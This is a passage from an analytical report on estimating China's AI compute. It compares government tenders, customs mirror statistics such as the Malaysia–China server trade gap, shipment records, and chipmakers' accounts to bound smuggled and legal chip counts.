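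Such a count can miss chips in several ways. Buyers often include a few chips in a large order for many products. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 military and government records for WireScreen, a corporate data company, and found American chips inside servers that sellers described as Chinese. Other buyers rent computing power, and their tenders may not contain a chip count. In December 2025, for example, a school at Beihang University, which is under American sanctions, sought "H200-level" computing power from a supplier. Private companies, including China's largest AI developers, generally don't have to publish their purchases.

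The count also depends on which buyers the investigator includes. Binhai county's tender for 384 H200s falls within the same months as C4ADS's search and is almost seven times as large as C4ADS's total, but the buyer was neither a university nor a research institute.

The results also depend on the search term. For her study of Xinjiang, Kondi searched about 420,000 project approvals for the Chinese term for "data center". This search might have missed a project that its developer called a "computing power center", as Yu calls the main building in Yiwu. A search for "Nvidia" returns too much, because it includes products that anyone may export. For example, one school's contract that Kondi examined specified Nvidia gaming cards well below the export limits.

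This kind of count is a minimum only if the chips in it were delivered. One of C4ADS's examples is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s, marked as not yet awarded. If the 56 include tenders like that one, "procured" is too strong. The same doubt applies to military buyers. Costello writes that the Chinese military continued acquiring Nvidia chips, while The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes the same research more cautiously, as showing that the military tried to acquire them. In March 2026, Reuters distinguished completed purchases from attempts. It found that four universities had bought servers with restricted chips, according to Capacity's *Chinese universities bought restricted AI servers* (2026). Rallies' *Chinese Military-Linked Universities Bought Super Micro Servers with Banned Nvidia A100 Chips* adds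 that two more had issued tenders with unclear outcomes.

Even a perfect search of these records would provide little information about how much AI compute China has. Fifty-six chips are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI believes smugglers brought in. The records are much more useful for identifying buyers and resellers, and for showing that a restricted model was still on sale in a given month.

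It is unclear whether Beijing has restricted access to the records since these investigations. C4ADS could still obtain contracts from as late as January 2026, and Costello found that the military had published many notices through its own official channels. Readers already have trouble checking the findings, because C4ADS cites its procurement records as "data holdings", which it provides on request. To find out whether a particular chip was ordered, promised or delivered, they have to ask for the document.

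## Customs records: national shares of AI chips and the gap in Malaysia's trade with China

Customs records list goods that have crossed a border, unlike tenders, which list chips that a buyer wants. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so nearly all of them cross at least one border on the way to a data center. In principle, an analyst could add up each country's imports to get its share of the world's AI compute. The main difficulty is that customs offices have no category for AI chips.

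### What customs offices record

Importers and exporters declare each good under a Harmonized System (HS) code, a number whose first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country. AI hardware can cross a border as a bare chip, a board with chips mounted on it, or a finished server, and each form has its own code.

| Form | HS code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and household appliances |
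| Board | 8473.30 | Computer parts of all kinds |
| Server | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and many desktop computers |

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that the codes for boards and servers are the ones Nvidia uses, but warns that HS codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. That is true of the four-digit heading 8471, which covers both. Laptops have their own six-digit code, but ordinary servers share theirs with AI servers.

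Analysts also disagree about which codes to use. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses code 8542.31 for AI chips and 8471.80, a code for miscellaneous computer units, for servers. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the chip code and $35 billion under the server code. The chip figure includes processors for almost every kind of device that has one, and the server figure leaves out any server that Nvidia's customers declared under the code Nvidia itself uses.

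Counting only bare chips would badly understate how many chips the United States receives. In 2023 it reported importing about $40 billion of chips, or 3% of world chip imports, although it uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that many chips enter the country inside phones, computers and other goods. Customs records count an Nvidia chip that arrives in a server as part of a computer.

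More detailed national codes help a little. American customs uses ten-digit codes, and Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, had a language model sort them by whether data centers use the goods. By this classification, AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Their value had grown by 73% since 2023, while the value of all other imports had grown by 3%. The difference is so large that AI is very probably the cause. However, the category covers everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, so the 23% includes much more than chips.

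Where customs offices publish quantities as well as values, analysts can also look at the average price. A server with eight advanced chips can cost $300,000, far more than an ordinary one, so a high average may indicate AI servers. But the average can be low even when a country spends heavily on AI servers, if it also imports many cheaper machines. If a country imports 100 such servers and 30,000 desktop computers at $1,000 each, the average price is about $2,000, although the AI servers account for half the spending.

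### Why two honest records differ

Every trade flow should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's statistics. Analysts look for gaps between these paired records, called mirror statistics, because a smuggler may deceive one customs office but not the other. However, the two records seldom match even when traders report honestly.

One reason is that importing countries usually include freight and insurance in a good's value, while exporting countries usually leave them out. This matters much less for servers than for gravel, because servers are worth a lot for their weight. Timing also causes small differences, since goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

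Trade through third countries can cause much larger gaps. By international convention, the importing country records where a good was made, while the exporting country records where it is going, as far as the exporter knows. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who resells it to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. Both records are correct, but an analyst comparing Malaysia's exports to China with China's imports from Malaysia will find a gap.

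Hong Kong has its own customs statistics, so a chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and on to Shenzhen counts as an export twice. AEI notes that this somewhat inflates the world total of about $800 billion in chip exports. Other goods pass through free zones, areas of a port or airport where they can wait for their next journey without formally entering the country. Countries differ in how they count this traffic, and many leave out goods that are only in transit.

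Some databases remove the gaps. OEC's figures come from BACI, which reconciles the exporter's and importer's reports into a single number. This is convenient for ranking countries, but looking for smuggling requires both original reports.

### The AI Chip Imports explorer

Before customs data came into use, comparisons between countries relied on known sites. In a note, the Federal Reserve (2026) compares national computing capacity using Epoch AI's data on large clusters of AI chips. It treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. An analyst can use customs records to count chips in buildings that nobody has found.

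Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database, on 27 October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the database combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Customs records alone would miss Huawei chips that are made and installed in China.

Any estimate of this kind has to turn money into computing power. In simplified form, the calculation for imported hardware is:

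AI compute (H100e) = (imports − exports) × share that is AI hardware ÷ price per H100e

If a country imported $1.2 billion of servers and exported $0.2 billion, and 80% of the remainder was AI hardware at $17,700 per H100e, it would have gained about 45,000 H100e.

A country's exports must be subtracted from its imports because the same chip can cross several borders, first on a board and then in a server. Waugh finds that Mexico is a key market for both American imports and American exports of AI-related products, as one would expect if companies send parts to Mexico and bring back finished servers. Counting imports alone would count those chips in both countries.

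The price per H100e is harder to get right because it changes with each generation of chips. Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.5 H100e but costs less than 2.5 times as much as an H100, so a price from 2023 would understate the compute in a 2026 shipment. Chips that a company designs for itself, such as Google's, may cross the border at close to their manufacturing cost, well below what Nvidia would charge for the same performance. Using Nvidia's prices to convert their value into H100e would give far too low a count, which would lower the American share in particular.

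Epoch AI found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, breaks down the American share by year using the explorer, which runs to June 2026. The share was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

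The share was little more than 60% from 2022 to 2024 but 72% for the whole period, so the first half of 2026 probably added more AI compute than those three years combined. Most of the compute added since 2022 therefore dates from 2025 and 2026, when American export controls were already strict.

China received 18% of the chips by number, according to Banyan Hill, but less than 10% of the compute. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. This is consistent with China buying H20s and Huawei chips while American companies bought Blackwells.

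Like site estimates, these shares describe where chips are, not who uses them.

Smuggling could also make estimates of China's share too low. Customs data would include a smuggled server only if somebody declared it on arrival in China. Epoch AI's median estimate of the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of what it believes China had. If a count missed all of this and was not corrected, a measured share of 10% would correspond to a true share of about 15%, and the United States would still have nearly five times as much compute as China.

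### Malaysia's missing exports

In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI, which published the comparison on 17 September 2026, says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia. Other factors could produce the same gap.

Smuggled goods could appear in Chinese statistics because the American ban on selling the chips did not make importing them illegal under Chinese law. A buyer could therefore declare a server truthfully on arrival. The seller in Malaysia had more reason to hide the trade, since American suppliers could cut off a customer who resold to China. Since July 2025, exporters have also needed a Malaysian permit for advanced American AI chips.

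Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport show how servers can go missing from the exporting country's trade records. *Customs Department Seizes RM52.9 Million In AI Chips At KLIA* reports that on 5 June 2026 customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the airport's free trade zone, declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian country. On 15 October they found 30 more, described as ordinary electronic goods. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* adds that officials suspect one group of at least five such attempts, worth over $25 million. If these servers had got through, Malaysian statistics might have included them as parts, or not at all if the free zone's traffic wasn't counted. A Chinese importer could still have declared them as servers.

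The seizures happened after the period Epoch studied, and officials haven't named the destination. The seizures make smuggling a plausible cause of the gap but don't show how much of it smuggling explains.

If all of the missing $3.2 billion was smuggled AI servers, it would have bought roughly 180,000 H100e at about $17,700 each, the price implied by the American criminal case over Supermicro's servers. That is 27% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

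The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. In another American case, prosecutors allege that 27 servers worth about $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If each server held eight H100-class chips, the price was about $35,000 per chip, and the trade gap would represent only about 91,000 H100e. Chinese import values might well include a smuggler's markup, which would make the lower figure more likely. Blackwell chips would make the higher one more likely, because they deliver more computing power per dollar.

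### Innocent explanations for the gap

Freight and insurance can't explain a gap this size, because they would have to add more than 500% to the value of the servers. Shipping delays can't explain it either. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so even if a full month's shipments fell outside the period in one country's records, more than $3 billion of the gap would remain.

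The gap could much more plausibly come from servers that Malaysian factories sold through a third country. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that the manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor, in southern Malaysia, since 2023. Super Micro's new production there began shipping at the end of 2024 and can reach 5,000 racks a month. If dealers in Singapore or Hong Kong sold some of these racks on to China, Chinese customs should have recorded Malaysia as the origin, while Malaysian customs should have recorded a different destination. At an assumed $200,000 a rack, 16,000 racks, or a little over three months of Super Micro's maximum output in Johor, would account for the whole gap.

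An analyst can test this explanation by adding Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong to its exports to China. If the total is still far below $3.8 billion, resale through those two places can't explain the whole gap. If the gap closes, the servers did take an indirect route, but that wouldn't show the shipments were legal, because smugglers use Singapore and Hong Kong too.

The country-of-origin rule also creates a problem for the smuggling explanation. A server made in Taiwan and reloaded in Kuala Lumpur should appear in Chinese statistics as Taiwanese. It would be part of the $3.8 billion only if somebody declared its origin as Malaysia, either by mistake or to hide where it came from. Smuggled servers whose origin was declared correctly would not appear in this comparison.

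Differences in customs codes could also explain part of the gap. If Malaysian exporters declared machines as parts while Chinese importers declared them as servers, the values should match better when an analyst adds the codes together. A better match wouldn't rule out smuggling, because the paperwork for the seized servers also listed them as "computer components".

Even if the servers are real and unreported, they may not contain restricted chips. Some could be ordinary servers, and American rules allowed the sale of H20s to China until April 2025. If an H20 cost $15,000, including its share of the server's cost, $3.2 billion would buy about 213,000 of them, or only 32,000 H100e. The average value per machine in Chinese records would help rule out ordinary servers but would be less useful for telling H20 servers from H100 servers.

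The figure of 180,000 H100e is therefore best read as the computing power the gap would represent if smuggling explained all of it and the price per H100e were fairly low. Smuggling through Malaysia could be higher, because the figure excludes servers that nobody declared in China or that entered through Hong Kong under another origin. According to Outlook India, The Information alleged that a network centred on the Singaporean company Megaspeed helped move at least $7.5 billion of chips into China, which Reuters could not verify. If true, that is more than twice the value of the gap.

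### The surge from Taiwan

Taiwan's exports of computer equipment to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. That implies about $400 million in March 2024. Exports rose to a record $2.74 billion in April, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). They totaled $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

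Both articles credit the same user of the social network X, so they don't confirm each other, though anyone can check the figures against Taiwan's official statistics. The headline's phrase "NVIDIA GPU imports" is also too specific, because the customs codes in the data include other goods. Still, laptops are unlikely to have caused a jump of this size in a year.

One possible explanation is that Malaysia was filling its own data centers. Technology companies were building there quickly, and Alibaba's cloud division opened its third Malaysian site in July 2025, according to TrendForce. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because a US rule limiting chip sales to countries such as Malaysia was due to take effect on 15 May. The US government withdrew the rule shortly before that date, but companies shipping servers in March could not count on its doing so.

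The other possible explanation is that the chips were in transit to China. Fortune (2025) reported in March that American officials took this possibility seriously enough to ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the exports began to accelerate just after Washington restricted chip sales to China, although demand for AI servers was also growing in countries with no such restrictions.

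Goods can also pass through Malaysia lawfully. The factories in Johor import boards and other parts from Taiwan and ship finished racks to customers all over the world. The March 2025 flow of $1.87 billion works out to about $374,000 for each of the 5,000 racks that Super Micro said it could make in a month, so the factories could have absorbed much of that flow if they were busy.

The entire $3.2 billion gap for 2024 and 2025 equals about half of what Taiwan sent to Malaysia in four months. China's statistics therefore suggest that most of the equipment stayed in Malaysia or went on to other countries, unless they miss most of the servers that came through Malaysia.

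An analyst could use satellite images to check how many of the servers stayed in Malaysia. At $17,700 per H100e, $6.45 billion of AI servers would hold about 364,000 H100e. They would need roughly 300 MW of IT power if they were all B200s and 510 MW if they were all H100s. The analyst could estimate from cooling equipment whether data centers with that much capacity opened there in the following months. If far less opened, the chips either went into storage or left the country.

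The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips sent to Malaysia but exempts American-owned buyers, so it may provide another clue to where the chips go. If Taiwan's exports to Malaysia now fall sharply, American-owned data centers were probably not the main destination. But a fall wouldn't show whether the chips had been going to smugglers or to Malaysian companies that rent them to Chinese customers, because the rule affects both.

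### Records of single shipments

National statistics do not name companies, but for some countries analysts can also obtain records of individual shipments, which typically list the sender, recipient, goods and value. In 2024, C4ADS used such records to find a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company was also exporting similar hardware.

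C4ADS (2026) later identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At the Supermicro price, the total is about 760 H100e. Some of the chips were AD102s, which Nvidia also uses in gaming cards, so the real H100e total could differ considerably.

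One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Those chips appear to be part of the $13.4 million total, which would leave less than $5 million for all other trade over the three years. Tom's Hardware also reports that some high-value entries had suspiciously round declared values and no weight, freight or insurance figures. The values may be unreliable even where the shipments are real.

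A smaller search had similar results. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by an open-source investigation group, describes six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to a Vietnamese company called Etron, then to a company of the same name in Suzhou. C4ADS may have counted some of the same shipments, so adding the two totals could double-count them.

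The Malaysian gap is about 240 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments, even though C4ADS covered two more transit countries and an extra year. Much of the difference arises because C4ADS, as in its procurement search, counted only chips named in the records, so it would miss any that a smuggler declared as "computer components". A search of the paperwork would not have found the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026, which were worth about $12 million, nearly as much as all the shipments C4ADS found.

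Shipment records are available for only some countries, and they may leave out traffic through free zones. China's national import total has neither gap, as long as the importer declared the goods.

The rest of the difference comes from the $3.2 billion figure, which may include H20s, ordinary servers and goods shipped through Singapore for legitimate reasons, whereas C4ADS counted only restricted Nvidia chips. The factor of 240 therefore overstates how much smuggling C4ADS missed.

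The 760 H100e is too small to matter to an estimate of China's AI compute. The shipment records are more useful for investigating the gap. An analyst who finds the same Hong Kong importer behind several shipments can look up its owners and other suppliers, which isn't possible with national totals alone.

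## Company accounts: what chipmakers and server vendors disclose about sales to China

Companies that sell AI chips can distinguish them from other computer parts, which customs offices can't do. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD are listed in the United States, so they publish audited accounts, and regulators can punish them for false ones. Neither publishes the number of chips it has sold to China, so analysts estimate it by dividing revenue by price. This works best for chips designed specifically for the Chinese market.

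### From revenue to a chip count

You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI does this. They start with the revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division and remove networking equipment, which leaves what Nvidia calls Compute revenue. They divide this among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and estimate each model's price from press and analyst reports. In simplified form:

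Chips sold = Compute revenue × the model's share ÷ average price

AI compute (H100e) = chips sold × H100e per chip

The H20 calculation has two parts. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's Compute revenue was $102.3 billion, and China provided about 13% of the company's total revenue. Applying that share to Compute revenue gives $13.3 billion of H20 sales. For the following spring, before the ban, You et al. have a direct figure of $4.6 billion.

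| Period | H20 revenue | Average price | H20s sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1,090,000 | 163,000 |
| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | $17.9 billion | $12,000 | 1,494,000 | 223,000 |

The total is very close to the 1,495,352 H20s that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch's full model.

The chip price is one source of error in both estimates. You et al. put it at $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. These prices give a range of 1.24 to 1.79 million chips, or 186,000 to 268,000 H100e. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated 2024 sales at about a million H20s, worth more than $12 billion, which is close to the first row of the table.

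Figures from Nvidia also provide a partial test of the model as a whole. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Huang's figures excluded China, so they can't confirm the H20 count. The model also wasn't entirely independent of his figures. When Epoch fixed a programming error in January 2026, its estimate for H100s and H200s rose above Huang's figure, and Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly to bring the estimate back down.

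The first step of the method has become harder because, since the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia has divided Data Center revenue in its tables by type of customer instead of separating chips from networking.

### Which sales Nvidia attributes to China

A company can assign a sale to a country by the address on the invoice, the buyer's headquarters or where the chips are delivered, and these can be three different countries. Nvidia has changed which method it uses, which makes a large difference to China's share of its reported sales.

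Nvidia originally attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore and $17.1 billion to China in the year to January 2025, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. These figures were based on billing location, and Nvidia said in its annual report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of total revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so the $23.7 billion figure is not in itself evidence of large-scale smuggling.

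In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) describes the old basis as shipping destination, which can't be right because Nvidia shipped little to Singapore compared with the revenue it reported there. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) restates earlier years on the new basis, so the same sales can be compared on both bases.

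| Year to January 2025 | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Nvidia's reported sales to China rose by $7.9 billion, or 46%, even though it sold no additional chips. Much of the increase probably came from Chinese companies that had paid through Singapore.

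Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore office buys servers for a data center in Malaysia. If it buys them from Nvidia, Nvidia would have counted the sale towards Singapore on the old basis and counts it towards China on the new one. If it buys them from a Taiwanese server maker, the server maker is Nvidia's direct customer, so Nvidia now counts the sale towards Taiwan. Nvidia doesn't count the sale towards Malaysia in either case, even though the chips are there.

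On the headquarters basis, China's share of revenue in the year to January 2025 was 19% instead of 13%. Using 19% would raise the H20 estimate to about 2 million chips, or 300,000 H100e.

The lower share is probably closer to the truth, because the headquarters figure includes a lot besides AI chips delivered to China. Nvidia attributed $9.7 billion of revenue to China in the quarter to April 2025, and H20s made up less than half of it, at $4.6 billion. If H20s made up the same share of the previous year's $25.0 billion, Nvidia sold $11.9 billion of them that year, somewhat less than the $13.3 billion that the 13% share gives. Some of the difference could be due to the ban that cut short H20 sales in the April quarter.

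The headquarters figure became even less useful after the ban. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia attributed $19.7 billion of revenue to China, but its H20 sales there were only about $4.7 billion.

Nvidia (2026) reports that Chinese customers spent $7.88 billion on its products in the quarter to July 2026. Shipments of H200-class chips to China were less than 1% of Data Center revenue, or under $0.89 billion, so at least $6.99 billion was spent on other products. Gaming and workstation cards can't plausibly account for all of that. They belong to the Edge Computing division, which had worldwide revenue of $7.20 billion, so 97% of that revenue would have had to come from Chinese customers. Chinese companies must therefore have bought a substantial amount of other data center equipment.

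Some of the $7.88 billion may have been for networking gear or for chips that never went to China, because Chinese server makers such as Lenovo sell worldwide and can take delivery at factories abroad. Treating the whole sum as AI chips in China and dividing it by the price of an H200 would give around 300,000 chips, while Nvidia's own statement about shipments is consistent with at most about 35,000.

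### The H20 charge

In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer sell and for purchases it had already committed to. The charge reflects Nvidia's costs for chips that Chinese customers did not receive, so it isn't part of its sales to China, but it gives an idea of how many more H20s Nvidia expected to sell.

Later sales allow a rough estimate of how many H20s Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge covered. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that in the quarter to July 2025 Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to customers outside China and released $180 million it had set aside for the stock. If Nvidia had written off the full cost of those chips, they cost about 28% of their sale price. At that ratio, the whole charge would correspond to H20s worth about $16 billion, or 1.3 million chips, nearly as many as Nvidia had already sold. The number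 of finished chips was probably much lower, because some of the charge was for parts that Nvidia had ordered but not yet received.

Almost all H20s went to China, but $650 million worth were sold elsewhere. At $12,000 each, that would be about 54,000 chips, or 8,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's count stops in April 2025, so it doesn't include these sales.

Washington granted new H20 licences in August 2025. According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia's finance chief said they could bring in $2–5 billion in one quarter if the remaining problems were resolved. Nvidia later reported about $60 million of revenue under those licences, enough for around 5,000 chips.

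### What the filings say about the H200

An analyst can follow licensed H200 sales quarter by quarter in Nvidia's reports for 2026. Nvidia began receiving licences in February, but by late April it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In the next quarter, H200-class shipments to China were below the 1% ceiling. Nvidia said Beijing had restricted the sales. In the first half of the fiscal year, it recorded a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments.

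In August 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data center chips in China. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the company then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-class products there before ending the shipments. That forecast was far too low, whereas its finance chief's hopes for the H20 in 2025 had been far too high. Both outcomes depended on two governments, so an analyst does better to wait for reported sales.

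You et al. estimate that Nvidia charged $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025. If the price was the same in 2026, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 109,000 H200s, with a midpoint of about 94,000, each equal to one H100e. Under the American licences, the chips must pass through the United States for inspection, which subjects them to a 25% import tariff. Nvidia said in August that it hadn't been able to pass any of the tariff on to customers.

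Sales booked in earlier quarters can't account for most of the 600,000 H200s reportedly stuck in Hong Kong. With no revenue up to April and less than $0.89 billion in the next quarter, Nvidia's total licensed sales through October were under $3.3 billion. That would pay for about 129,000 chips, or 150,000 at the lowest price in the range, while 600,000 would have cost about $15 billion.

Nvidia might still own the other chips and not have recorded them as sold. At the 28% ratio, roughly 470,000 unsold H200s would have cost it about $3.4 billion, and it would probably have to take another large charge if it couldn't find buyers elsewhere. If no such charge appears in its next few reports, the 600,000 figure is probably wrong. US trade statistics provide another check, since chips that stop in the United States for inspection should appear there as exports to China or Hong Kong.

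### AMD's accounts

AMD designed the MI308X for China under the same export rules as the H20. Its accounts are much less helpful than Nvidia's because it reports AI chips and ordinary server processors together as data center revenue. Working from a few remarks by the company, mainly that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, You and colleagues estimate that the chips' quarterly share of data center revenue ranged from 25% to 53%.

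The evidence for China is even thinner. You et al. say it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the MI308X in large numbers. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch estimate of 32,500 chips, equivalent to about 21,500 H100s. If each cost $10,000 to $15,000, like the chip it is based on, AMD would have earned $325 million to $490 million in revenue.

When the US government restricted the MI308X in April 2025, AMD took a charge of about $800 million and estimated the effect on that year's results at $1.5–1.8 billion. Both figures exceed the estimated value of all the MI308X chips it had sold. Either AMD expected its Chinese sales to grow quickly, or the estimate of 32,500 chips is too low. At $12,500 a chip, lost sales of $1.5–1.8 billion would be 120,000 to 144,000 chips, or roughly 80,000 to 95,000 H100e. Each MI308X adds more computing power than four H20s, so even a modest number of uncounted sales would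 affect the total.

### Server makers

Most Nvidia chips reach their users in servers that another company has built. Servers that Nvidia packaged itself made up about 20% of its data center revenue, according to a 2023 estimate (cited in You et al.). Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the rest. An analyst who added these companies' Chinese sales to Nvidia's would therefore count the same chips twice. Servers also cost more than the chips inside them, by an estimated 38% for an eight-chip H100 server.

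These companies' sales figures are usually too broad to identify AI chips in China. Dell divides its revenue between the United States and all other countries, and Supermicro reports Asia as a region. IEIT, the Chinese server maker formerly called Inspur, separates domestic from foreign sales, but its domestic sales include ordinary servers as well as machines with H20s or Chinese chips. Foxconn Industrial Internet has its head office in Shenzhen and builds servers for American cloud companies, so its revenue can rise without any of the chips staying in China. Its parent is Taiwanese, and Nvidia doesn't explain in its reports which country it assigns such a customer to.

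If a Chinese server maker's inventory of components rose sharply just before a rule change, such as the H20 ban, it had probably bought chips early and would deliver them later. But the accounts give the value of the inventory, not the number of chips, and memory or ordinary processors could explain the rise.

American prosecutors allege that people at Supermicro helped divert servers to China. In October 2024, around the time of the alleged diversion, Ernst & Young resigned as the company's auditor, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. The resignation was a good reason to distrust Supermicro's accounts, but an outsider could not have inferred from it that servers were going to China, because the auditor's stated concerns were about governance and internal controls.

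The sales could have looked ordinary in Supermicro's accounts. The alleged buyer was in Southeast Asia, so its purchases would have counted as Asian revenue. American companies must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, and for Supermicro that threshold was about $2.2 billion in the year to June 2025. ChinaTalk puts the alleged scheme at $2.6 billion, so the buyer could have stayed below the threshold unless about 85% of the sales fell within a single year.

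### Chinese chipmakers

Company accounts also provide information on chips made in China, but they cover the smaller companies best. ChinaTalk's estimate of domestic chips breaks down as follows.

| Designer | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
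| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |

The last seven companies in the table are independent designers, most of which have sold shares to the public. A company must publish a prospectus before listing in Shanghai or Hong Kong, and this may include the number of chips sold, average prices and its largest customers' share of revenue. This is more than Nvidia discloses about China. But the seven companies provide only about 107,000 H100e, or 12% of the total. T-Head and Kunlunxin are parts of much larger groups, and Huawei is not listed.

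ChinaTalk considers its domestic total more reliable than its figures for smuggling and rental because the numbers can come directly from company reports. That is true for the small designers, but for Huawei, which provides more than three quarters of the total, ChinaTalk relies on outside analysts, who disagree widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B chip and 653,000 of the 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 Huawei chips in total, although it may have excluded those with foreign parts.

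You et al. estimated about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs for that year, equivalent to 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers would come to about 390,000 H100e, well below that interval. The interval therefore looks too narrow, unless there are good reasons to dismiss Bernstein's estimate entirely.

Huawei sometimes discloses numbers in speeches. In August 2025 one of its board members said the company had deployed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province, with a combined 75.8 exaflops, according to Geopolitechs. That is about 318 teraflops per card. The usual 16-bit rating is 320 teraflops for the 910B and about 800 for the 910C, so nearly all the cards were probably 910Bs, even though Huawei was advertising its newer 910C systems at the same site. Given that deployment, the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is hard to accept as a measure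 of Huawei's total supply, though some of the Guizhou cards must date from earlier years.

Even the detailed accounts have to be read carefully. Hygon also sells ordinary processors and Moore Threads also sells gaming cards, so dividing either company's total revenue by the price of an AI chip would overestimate how many AI chips it sold. The figures also go out of date quickly. ChinaTalk's count for Iluvatar runs to June 2025, and those for Moore Threads and Enflame cover roughly the same period.

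A jump in a chip designer's prepayments may mean larger shipments in later quarters, because the designer has to pay its factory and memory suppliers months before it has chips to sell. It may also mean that suppliers now want more money in advance, or that the company is stockpiling parts because it fears new export controls. The largest customers' share of revenue can help identify buyers. If one unnamed customer provides most of a designer's sales and a big internet company has announced a large order, the chips probably went to that company.

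### The total for legal foreign chips

ChinaTalk adds up the foreign chips that China bought legally from 2020 onwards:

| Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

The 90% interval is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. ChinaTalk attributes its width mainly to uncertainty about the A100. That uncertainty can't fully explain the lower half of the range, because removing every A100 would still leave about 400,000 H100e. Prices must matter too, especially the H20's.

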